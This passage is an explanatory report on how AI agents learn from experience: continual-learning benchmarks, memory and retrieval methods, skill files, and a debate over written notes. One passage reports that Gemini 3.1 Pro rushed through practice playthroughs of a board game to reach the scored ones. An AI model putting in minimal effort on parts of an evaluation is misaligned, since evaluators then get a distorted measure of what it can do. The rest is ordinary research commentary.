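Systems also differ in how much room they have to improve. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

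normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

On a test with a maximum score of 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%, because it has closed a quarter of the distance to a perfect score. A system that rises from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a gain of 25%, although few users would notice the change. The gain is negative if experience makes the system worse.

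### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, consists of six sequences of related problems. Each sequence has a hidden structure, such as the layout of a database or the habits of a poker opponent, that a system can discover only by working through the problems. Conditions also change during a sequence, so some of what the system has learned becomes outdated or irrelevant. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

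The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the published totals for the system with the highest overall gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window.

| Task | Problems | What a system can learn | What changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates that groups of products share | The store whose data it sees; irrelevant data columns | 71% |
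| Answering database questions | 40 | Table names, price formats and other quirks | Tables and columns, after question 20 | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become active | 24% |
| Repairing software | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | A second project replaces the first | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Risk factors common to five studies of an invented disease | Variables, codes and types of patient | 7% |
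| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed strategy of each opponent | The opponent, four times | 3% |

These figures average 25.4%, the benchmark's headline result. The sales forecasts account for much of that, and without them the average would be about 16%. The system hardly improved at poker, although its opponents followed rigid rules and an expert who knew those rules could have exploited them heavily.

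Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method, and ran each task five times with all but one of them. The two models that they tried with the most methods had these overall gains:

| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding harness with compaction (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
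| Notes that the model writes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Automatic extraction and retrieval of facts (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook revised after every problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

The evidence supports the conclusion that dedicated memory systems gave no overall advantage, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that simply keeping the history outperforms them. GPT-5.4 did equally well with Mem0 and with its full history, and the full-history result had a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the test, had slightly different figures in late November 2026. There, Sonnet's full history and Claude Code tied at 24.1%, and GPT-5.4's gain from its own notes had doubled to 15.6%. Still, the playbook method cost about $63 for the six tasks, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its full history, and produced less than half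 the gain. Sequences this short also reveal little of memory systems' main advantage, which is that they can keep working after the history outgrows the context window.

Some systems did worse because of what they remembered. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 times the standard compulsory bet when it treated each hand as new, but only 115 times when it kept notes on its opponents. Five of the twelve systems did worse at poker with memory than without it. Luck with the cards can't explain the difference, because the deals were fixed in advance and the same for every system.

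A gain of 25% may be better than it sounds, because the maximum in the formula is unrealistic for some of the tasks. Reaching it in the database task would require a system to answer every question about an unfamiliar database, including the first, without looking anything up, which no person could do. Snorkel AI was still collecting human results for some of the tasks in November, so nobody yet knows whether a competent analyst would gain 30% or 80%. The benchmark can show that current systems learn less than they might, but comparing them with people requires those results.

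### False beliefs that persist

The database task shows how experience can mislead a system. The database holds Amazon product reviews under abbreviated names and in inconsistent formats. For example, electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15, or 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system that remembers where the electronics reviews are can count the verified purchases with one query, while a system without that memory needs two or three.

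After question 20, a simulated database migration adds a column with updated prices for electronics products but leaves the old column in place. A query that uses the old column still runs without an error and returns a plausible number, so a system that relies on its memory will answer quickly but incorrectly.

Asawa and colleagues observed that leading systems often held on to incorrect beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They don't report how often this happened. One plausible explanation is that a conclusion such as "prices are in this column" stays in the history or notes as a fact, without the evidence behind it. Each later answer that relies on it then looks like further support. Feedback that an answer was wrong also doesn't identify which assumption caused the mistake, so the model may attribute the mistake to its latest query rather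 than to an assumption it made twenty questions earlier.

Systems can also revise their beliefs too readily. In one run of the sales task, a system gave its most recent score more weight than several years of evidence about New York. After scoring 0.945, it concluded that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames there and changed its forecast to about 228 sales a year with no growth. After the next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated demand for the same product, and its new forecast rose from 321 sales to 580 over five years, or about 16% a year.

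A third run failed in another way. Before the fifteenth study of the invented disease, the system had seen studies that measured family history, a protein ratio and mental ability. The fifteenth study measured none of these, so the system could estimate survival for 28 of the 36 patient groups only from the earlier evidence. Instead, it treated those groups as part of a different study, gave them all the same three probabilities, which were the averages for the current patients, and earned almost nothing.

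In all three cases, the system had access to the information it needed. Storing more information would not have helped it decide when a belief was out of date, how much weight to give one disappointing result, or whether an old finding applied to a new group of patients.

### Stability and plasticity

A learner has to keep what it knows (stability) and learn more (plasticity), and improving one often worsens the other. For example, someone who never questions a procedure will use it correctly until it changes, and then keep using the old version. Asawa and colleagues split the normalised gain into two parts to see which of these abilities produced it.

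They divide each sequence at the points where conditions change. On the first problem after a change, the system has had no feedback about the new conditions, so it can improve on a fresh start only by applying older knowledge. The gain on these problems is the stability part. All the other problems follow some feedback under the current conditions, and the gain on them is the plasticity part. The formula weights each part by its share of the sequence, so the two add up to the total:

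normalised gain = stability part + plasticity part

Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full histories and Claude Code produced the most plastic learning. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stable learning, so they improved mainly while conditions stayed the same and got worse after each change. Notes may help after a change because they require the model to extract a general lesson, while a full history preserves recent details that are most useful for the next similar problem.

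The stability part measures only whether old knowledge helps under new conditions. It doesn't directly test retention in the ordinary sense, which is whether a system can return to an old task and perform as well as before. Poker comes closer to testing this, since two of the opponents come back later. By the published formula, the stability part also depends on very few problems. The database task has only two first problems among its 40, and the system has no experience yet when it attempts one of them.

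### Newer models in longer exercises

In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems. None used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so the leaderboard can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 has the same weaknesses.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) includes later models. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task has five levels, and a system must pass one to reach the next. Later levels rely on tools, data, preferences or strategies from earlier ones. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness can save memories and reusable skills. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness passed 33.2% of the levels.

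The paper treats these results as evidence that continual learning is difficult for current systems, but they don't measure gain from experience, because no system also attempted the levels without its earlier experience. The scoring also makes a system with constant skill appear to get worse, because each failure ends a task. A system that passed 76% of the levels it attempted and never learned anything would pass about 47% of all levels and finish about 25% of the tasks, which is close to what Opus 5 achieved. The real levels vary in difficulty, so this calculation doesn't prove that Opus 5 learned nothing, but it does show that Opus 5's score is compatible with a wide range of learning abilities.

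On the exam, a second attempt after detailed feedback raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a single submission per level. This shows that systems can use feedback to correct a report, but not that their first attempt at the next report will be better.

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, found clear improvement over a longer period of feedback. It let agents work on each of 134 tasks for up to 12 hours and fitted a curve to their average performance:

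S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time in hours, S_max is the level that performance approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half that level, and β controls the shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, which gives about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. The agents clearly benefited from more time on their tasks. But an agent that works longer on one task can also build on more of its earlier work, so the curve combines learning with ordinary progress on an unfinished job.

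### Ten playthroughs of an unfamiliar board game

Replaying a game from the start isolates learning, because a player keeps nothing from the last game except what it has learned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, applies this in EBR-bench, a test in which systems repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it needs little spatial reasoning and is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The test covers only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play and offer 21 objectives. The system gets the rules and a card database, and can write notes that stay available when compaction shortens its history.

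Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. Without the repeated playthroughs, an observer could easily have mistaken the higher scores for progress in learning.

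Much of the trouble came from a mechanic called fatigue. Hazards and hostile creatures remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got about 7.7 rounds, while a random player loses 3.5 and gets 5.3. The models often chased objectives without first dealing with nearby dangers, and they kept making this mistake however many times they played.

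The models also experimented too little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the models could have tried different decks in the rest without lowering their score. But each model used a single one of 32 broad deck types in at least half of those practice playthroughs, and some never used another. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

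To test whether better notes would solve the problem, Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice. The models then completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, still well short of the expert. They had therefore failed to discover good advice for themselves, and they also struggled to follow it. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which had a larger effect.

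### Improvement by October

In late July, Epoch began measuring learning in a way that resembles gain. It compares a system's better score from the last two games of a ten-game run with its better score from a separate two-game run. In the two-game run, the system is told that both games count and that it has no time to practise. Both scores are the better of two games, so the longer run gets no more chances at a lucky score.

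At first the differences were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch also saw more capable models take better notes. The July result was a fair description of the models Epoch tested then, but critics can no longer use it to claim that AI systems don't improve at the game. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the gain of 5 comes from one setting and Epoch had reduced its larger experiments from ten runs to five.

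Epoch AI recruited 15 people between 15 July and 15 August 2026 to compare with the AI systems, and the published results include 13 of them. They came from the personal and professional networks of the people who built the benchmark, and had varying experience of games, including this one. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for completing 10 objectives and 50% for completing 15. They used a text interface on the same game engine as the AI systems, and could end their practice early if they announced which two games would count. The best player completed all 21 objectives. Epoch reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best person.

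These scores compare how well people and models play. How much they learn is harder to compare, because a person can't forget eight games and start again. Epoch therefore measured human learning by subtracting the best score in the first two games from the best score in the last two. The people knew that their first games would not count, so they may have used them to explore, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch read the records and saw no one treat the early games as unimportant. Previous experience could make the improvement look smaller, since someone who already knew the game had less left to learn. The human and AI learning figures are therefore only roughly comparable, even though both are counts of objectives.

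### The card that Epoch banned

Astra's rise was partly due to a single card, which lets a player bypass much of the work of avoiding fatigue and travelling efficiently. Epoch AI reported on 7 October that the model got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting this card. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it, though the best human player had done so.

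Epoch considered the strategy legitimate but banned the card in September because it wanted to measure broader learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". When it tested several other leading models without the card, their best scores did not change significantly, so the older results are probably still comparable.

The ban is reasonable for a test of how well systems learn to manage a complex game, but it rules out a discovery that a good learner should make. Most jobs have shortcuts, and finding one is often the most valuable thing a new employee learns. But the perfect scores don't show whether Astra found the shortcut through practice. A system that reads well could notice the card's power in the database before the first game. It would then score 21 in both the short and long runs, so its gain would be zero.

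### How much depends on the set-up

Epoch also found that scores depended on when compaction began. It compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one at about 90% of each model's context window, usually 880,000 or 950,000 tokens. The table shows how each model's score changed at the lower threshold, with percentages converted into objectives.

| Model | Change in score (percentage points) | Change in objectives |
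|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Four of the five models did at least as well with less of their history available word for word, which fits the evidence that long inputs can impair reasoning. Fable 5 was the exception, and Epoch still runs the Fable models at the higher threshold. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the choice of threshold made about as much difference as practice did for most leading models in October, when they gained 2 to 3 objectives. A poorly chosen threshold may therefore make a model appear unable to learn.

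Epoch hired Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors praised the game as a benchmark but criticised it as a test of continual learning. They thought the set-up was "under-eliciting", meaning it drew out less ability than the models had. Agents learned only through notes and compaction summaries. They left contradictions in their notes and let the notes fill with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested adding compulsory sessions for reorganising notes, warning agents before compaction, compacting between games, using one compaction method for all models, and running many more playthroughs.

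Epoch answered a related request, for experiments that isolate the effect of notes and compaction, with its comparison of short and long runs. It rejected most of the other suggestions. It thought a test of long tasks should measure how well systems keep their notes in order and cope with compaction. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost much more and had little effect. It also kept each company's own compaction method, since customers would normally use it. Epoch still accepted that the test probably doesn't measure the most the systems could learn.

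Both positions are defensible because they concern different questions. A company that wants to know what an agent will do with ordinary software should prefer Epoch's set-up. A critic who denies that current models can learn from experience needs stronger evidence, because a person who failed in the same way might succeed after being told to tidy their notes every evening. If such a simple instruction produced large gains in a model, the weakness would be in its habits or its harness, and would be poor evidence about the limits of language models. The uncorrected contradictions are harder to dismiss because they resemble the persistent false beliefs in the database task, even though the games, models and memory arrangements were different.

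### When past experience is useful

A system can also fail to improve because its earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) controls for this through the order and content of its tasks, which cover coding, online research, and language understanding and reasoning. In its compositional streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For example, an agent might write code to read dates in one task and need that code to combine two sets of invoices in another. The naive streams don't guarantee such a connection between tasks.

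The memory designs differed little on the naive streams, presumably because even a good memory can't help when there is nothing to reuse. On the controlled streams, they differed more clearly in plasticity. A test made up of unrelated tasks could therefore make all memory systems look equally poor, even if they would perform differently on related tasks.

Gains were often small on naive streams and on separate tasks held back for testing, and memory sometimes made performance worse. To investigate, Shu and colleagues built MemProbe, a method that stores past interactions, insights and skills separately and filters out unreliable experiences before saving them. They conclude that memory designs need to better balance learning new things with reliably reusing old ones.

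*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measured one way that memory can harm performance. A coding agent repaired several kinds of program over 12 rounds and saved instructions as it went. Compared with an agent that never updated its memory, it scored about 0.008 lower when it could apply any instruction to any task, and 0.055 higher when it retrieved only instructions from the same kind of task. In another comparison, with the same saved instructions, restricting their use raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, so the instructions were useful but the agent had been applying them to the wrong tasks.

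Carefully ordered tasks show what a system can do when its earlier experience is relevant. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields by increasing difficulty. It found that working through them in sequence usually helped, but how much varied widely by model and field. In real work, one task rarely prepares an employee so well for the next.

### Months of experience and changes to the weights

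Most of these tests are short compared with a job. The sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain between 12 and 120 problems, and EBR-bench now uses ten playthroughs. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can last longer, but longer tests cost more and are harder to validate. In a talk transcript published by the conference AI Engineer, Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons". Continual Learning Bench tests sample-efficient online learning much better than it tests stability over long horizons.

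A system that improves over 40 database questions might keep improving for six months, level off once it knows the table names, or get worse as outdated notes pile up. *SCLATE* (2026) offers one way to find out, by running agents on a simulated clock through work that spans days or weeks, with the harness and memory software they would normally use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should follow how a system changes over time, because a score from before deployment may not describe the system a few months later.

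Continual Learning Bench has so far tested only systems that learn through context, notes or retrieval, and neither Continual Learning Exam nor EBR-bench updated any model's weights. Their results therefore can't show whether a system that trained on its own experience would do better. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* compared learning with and without weight updates on news events, software changes and users' evolving preferences, and found systematic failures in both.

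## Can retrieval and external notes replace memory?

A system with fixed weights can retain what it learned from one day to the next only if something outside the model stores it. The software for this ranges from search engines over company documents to programs that an agent writes to reuse later. In every case, the system has to record the right information, find it again, choose the current version when two entries conflict, and act on it.

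### Splitting, embedding and searching

Most retrieval systems first cut documents into passages, often a few hundred tokens long. A separate network called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. The embedding model is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. It also turns each question into a vector, which the software compares with all the stored ones. The software then places the best-matching passages in the language model's context window. A search for "holiday allowance" can therefore find a passage about annual leave that doesn't contain either word.

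Splitting the text into passages can itself destroy information. Suppose a contract gives wholesale customers a discount and the next sentence says "this does not apply in December". If the split falls between them, the second passage no longer shows what "this" refers to. Embedding models can also confuse strings that look alike but mean different things, such as two invoice numbers that differ only by a pair of swapped digits.

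Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the number of dimensions in the vectors also limits which sets of documents a search can return. If users may want any set of k documents from a store, each set must have a query vector that scores every document in it above every document outside it, by a safe margin. For any two different sets of k documents, the first includes some document A that the second lacks, and the second includes some document B that the first lacks. The first set's query must score A well above B, and the second's must do the reverse, so the two query vectors cannot lie close together. Each set therefore needs its own region of the vector space, and a space with few dimensions has room for only a limited number of these regions.

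If all vectors have length 1 and the margin is 2γ, at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ sets fit into d dimensions. The number of dimensions must therefore satisfy

d ≥ log(number of possible sets) ÷ log(1 + 1/γ)

For γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, the minimum is:

| Documents in the store | Any 2 documents | Any 10 | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
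| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The theorem therefore rules out some searches that need hundreds of documents from a very large collection, but it hardly constrains an assistant that looks up two notes out of 10,000. The theorem also assumes that users might want every possible set, including sets of documents that have nothing in common.

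The number of dimensions actually needed is higher than the theorem's minimum. In an idealised experiment, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, with no language involved. They needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair out of 100 documents, although the theorem's minimum is 4. Extrapolating from small cases like this one, they estimated that vectors with 1,024 dimensions would fail at about 4 million documents, even for pairs.

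### The LIMIT test and its remedies

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT to see how real embedding models perform. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Exactly two people match each question. The answers come from a group of only 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

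The single-vector models struggled to get 20% of the right people into their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best model placed fewer than 60% of the right people in the top two. Training one model on similar questions hardly helped, so unfamiliar material was not the main problem.

The theorem doesn't explain these failures. In the idealised experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version, and the models had 1,024 to 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the results suggest other weaknesses. LIMIT is therefore better evidence that current embedding models use their dimensions poorly than that they have reached a mathematical ceiling.

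One remedy is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each token, matches each part of the question with the closest part of the document, and adds up the matches. One such model did much better on LIMIT without solving it, but it has to store far more vectors. Keyword search, which favors documents that share rare words with the question, came close to a perfect score. But when Weller and colleagues replaced words in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the keyword score fell by more than 89%, while a leading embedding model's score fell by 39%. Combining keyword and embedding search covers some of the weaknesses of each.

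A language model can also read the documents and choose among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and 1,000 questions in one prompt and answered every question correctly. Reading a large collection this way for every question would be too expensive, so developers normally use such a model to reorder the results of a cheaper search, which means the model can't find a document that the search missed.

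The theorem limits what one query can return, but an agent can search more than once. To find novels that date from 1849 or are by George Sand, it can run two searches and merge the lists. Its success then depends on how well it chooses its queries. In experiments on questions that require evidence from several documents, GPT-5 with a keyword search tool answered 51% correctly, while the open model Qwen3-Coder answered 12.7% correctly with the same tool.

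### Facts, playbooks and skill files

Unlike company documents, which already exist, an agent's memories have to be written. *Mem0* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes them. After an exchange with the user, the model extracts short statements that seem worth keeping. The software looks up similar statements in the store, and the model then either adds the new one, uses it to update or delete an old one, or leaves the store unchanged. As with compaction, any detail the model leaves out is lost unless the original conversation is also kept.

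ACE, short for Agentic Context Engineering, stores advice about how to do a task. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second examines the attempt for lessons, and a third turns the lessons into entries for a playbook, which the first copy reads before its next attempt. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on this method for Vietnamese education, expresses it in two equations:

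Pₜ₊₁ = Apply(Pₜ, Δₜ) and φₜ₊₁ = φₜ

After each task, a set of edits Δ changes the playbook P, while the weights φ stay the same. The equations do not specify how to produce good edits or which entries to show the model once the playbook is long. *DeepEdu-F* argues that these two choices determine whether the agent improves.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method that edits single entries in a model's notes because rewriting all of them can destroy information. The paper describes an earlier method in which the model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

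ACE raised the average score of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, from 42.4% to 59.5%. The agent never saw the correct answers, but it could tell whether its code had run. It had no such signal on a task of labelling terms in financial documents. Accuracy on that task rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE received the correct answer after each attempt, and fell to 67.3% when it didn't. Without reliable feedback, an agent can fill its playbook with wrong lessons and then follow them.

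Skill files are a more flexible kind of note. A skill is a folder with written instructions for one type of work and sometimes programs to run. People or agents can write it, and the agent opens it when a task calls for it. Skills need maintenance like any other software, and their instructions and programs can become inconsistent with each other. *SkillScriptBench* (2026) tests agents on 350 tasks that involve repairing skills without breaking the parts that already work.

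### Treating a long text as data

A recursive language model works on a text without loading all of it into its context window. The harness stores the text in a Python session and initially gives the model little more than the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and send the pieces to further model calls. The results go into variables in the same session. Only a shortened version of what the code prints enters the model's context window, so a long text can't fill it.

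This method suits a search for goods that a supplier has billed twice. The model could write a loop that uses a cheaper model to extract the supplier, date, amount and description from each of the 4,000 invoices. Ordinary code could then find pairs with similar amounts, and further model calls could check whether the descriptions refer to the same goods. No call would need to handle more than two invoices.

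*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared this method with several others. The table gives GPT-5's scores on research questions over 1,000 documents, counting questions from Oolong, and a harder version of Oolong in which the answer depends on comparing pairs of entries.

| Method | Research, 6–11M tokens | Counting, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
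| Whole text in the context | Too long | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Keyword search tool | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

An ordinary coding agent that could open the text as a file did as well as the recursive system on the research questions, where most of the text was irrelevant. The recursive calls made the most difference on the pairs task, where the model had to judge every entry before comparing them. The text for that task was only 32,000 tokens long, so a lack of room in the context window did not cause the original difficulty.

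The method relies on the model's ability to divide up the work. Qwen3-Coder often made programming errors, and on questions about large code collections its score fell from 56% with one level of calls to 44% with three. Recursion also lets the model handle more text but doesn't help it retain information between sessions, because the session's variables disappear when it closes unless the harness saves them. But if an agent keeps a full record of its work on disk, the same technique lets it inspect months of history without first guessing which parts to summarise.

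### The cyclist with a broken leg

A change in a user's life shows how each of the four steps can fail. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions biking to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a leg broken while playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it makes the first one a bad basis for planning next week's commute. The paper's test has 400 such cases, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

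The first problem is what the system writes. It may save the broken leg as a medical fact and leave the note about cycling unchanged. Chao and colleagues examined this step in LightMem, which did best among the five existing memory systems they tested. When new information arrived, LightMem's three closest matches included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. Deleting the note would also be wrong, because the user may cycle again once the leg heals. A good entry would say that the user normally cycles but can't at the moment.

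Next, the system has to find the newer note. A request for a commuting plan resembles "rides a bike to work" much more than "broke a leg playing basketball", so search by meaning favours the old note. For requests of this kind, LightMem's top 20 results included the new information 67.8% of the time. For direct questions about whether the old fact still held, the old entry ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new one in 5.2%.

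If an outdated note and its replacement both reach the context window, the model still has to use the right one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this step in isolation in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave two open models four numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaced a lower one about the same subject. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 87.8%. In every new error, the model chose the outdated version.

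Both models are small, and many of the "current" facts in this experiment were false in the real world. For example, one statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' training favoured the old answer, Beaumarchais. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate the effect of an outdated note from the effect of familiar knowledge. Familiar knowledge would not affect answers about a user's commute.

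Finally, the model has to apply the updated information. Chao and colleagues tested this by asking about each change in three ways. For the cyclist, they would ask whether the user still cycles to work, request a commuting plan, or request a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". On changes with indirect consequences, like the broken leg, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the full history in its context succeeded on 69% of the direct questions, 55% of the ordinary requests and only 14% of the requests that assumed the old fact. It had the best overall result of the models tested, none of which was newer than spring 2026. A model can therefore answer correctly that the user has stopped cycling and still write the maintenance plan when the request assumes the user cycles.

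Most of these errors would be easier to prevent when the new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that searches for older entries the new information might affect and has a model mark each as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did much worse on ordinary requests, scoring 43% when the change was indirect, so better record-keeping did not solve the problem of applying the updated information. People also designed the categories CUPMem uses to organize information about a user's life, and a store for another kind of work would need different ones.

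### Teaching the saxophone by letter

Patel has a more basic objection to written memory. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he says that a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. He then imagines a teacher who sends each student away after the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, so the teacher improves the instructions for the student after that. No child would learn the saxophone this way, but Patel thinks it is the only way users can teach language models.

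The example is convincing because playing the saxophone depends on fine control of breath, lips and fingers that a reader can't get from a description. Notes would be of little use to current models if they had to learn every task as beginners. But a model that reads notes about a company's invoices already knows how to read, calculate and write code. It is more like an experienced saxophonist with amnesia who joins a new band and reads in a folder that the drummer rushes and the third song is now in B flat. Those notes might well be enough to get the saxophonist through that night's concert, even though they couldn't have taught anyone to play.

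Notes help less when the reader lacks one of the skills the task requires. For example, in Epoch AI's board-game experiment, an experienced player's advice helped the models but did not bring them close to the expert's score.

A saved program can avoid the problem because an agent can use it without acquiring the skill needed to write it. An agent may need an hour of trial and error to write code that reads a supplier's badly scanned invoices. A copy of the agent started the next day can run that code in seconds and get the same results, even if it could not have written the code itself. GPT-6 Astra did something similar within a game when it built and then reused a route finder. A program can't play the saxophone for the next student, but much office work consists of operations on text and data that a program can carry out.

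The evidence suggests that whether written procedures help an agent depends on who writes them and what the writer knows. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared agents with no skill files, with files that people had selected, and with files that an agent had written. In its three main comparisons of written sources, the selected files raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while the agent's own files lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points from the same benchmark. It also reports that focused instructions helped by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation was slightly harmful.

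The agents' poor results seem to offer Patel only limited support, because *SkillsBench* had them write the skill files without solving the task. It therefore did not test whether they could write down what they had learned from practice. *Skill∞* (2026) used an automatic process to improve the files repeatedly, and agents with the resulting files passed 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 56.4% for files selected by people and 45.5% with no files. Text can therefore convey at least some procedural skill when the writer has a way to find out what works.

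The saxophone students lack feedback too. Each gets only one attempt, so no student hears two in a row. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing when something went well or badly. He thinks current systems judge their own results less reliably than people do and learn less from each one. This fits ACE's results on financial documents, where the method harmed performance when the agent wasn't told which answers were right.

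Patel's own writing is a harder case than the invoices. He describes working on an essay with a model whose first suggestions are bad. After he rewrites several paragraphs himself, the model starts making good suggestions, but it loses this understanding of his style when the session ends. A summary such as "prefers short, lively sentences" would preserve little of it. However, the harness could save his rewritten paragraphs along with the model's drafts and load them all the next day, like the note about invoice dates. These examples can convey aspects of his style that neither Patel nor the model could put into words.

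This works only while the examples fit in the context window. After six months there would be thousands of corrections, some contradictory, and the system would have to select or compress them. Patel reports that Claude Code often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. The distinction between facts and skills is therefore less useful than it first appears. Notes can preserve a skill if the system can express it as a program, a procedure the reader can follow, or a manageable number of examples. They are least likely to preserve a skill that depends on small adjustments over thousands of attempts, such as an editor's sense of which clip an audience will enjoy.

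### Otto's notebook

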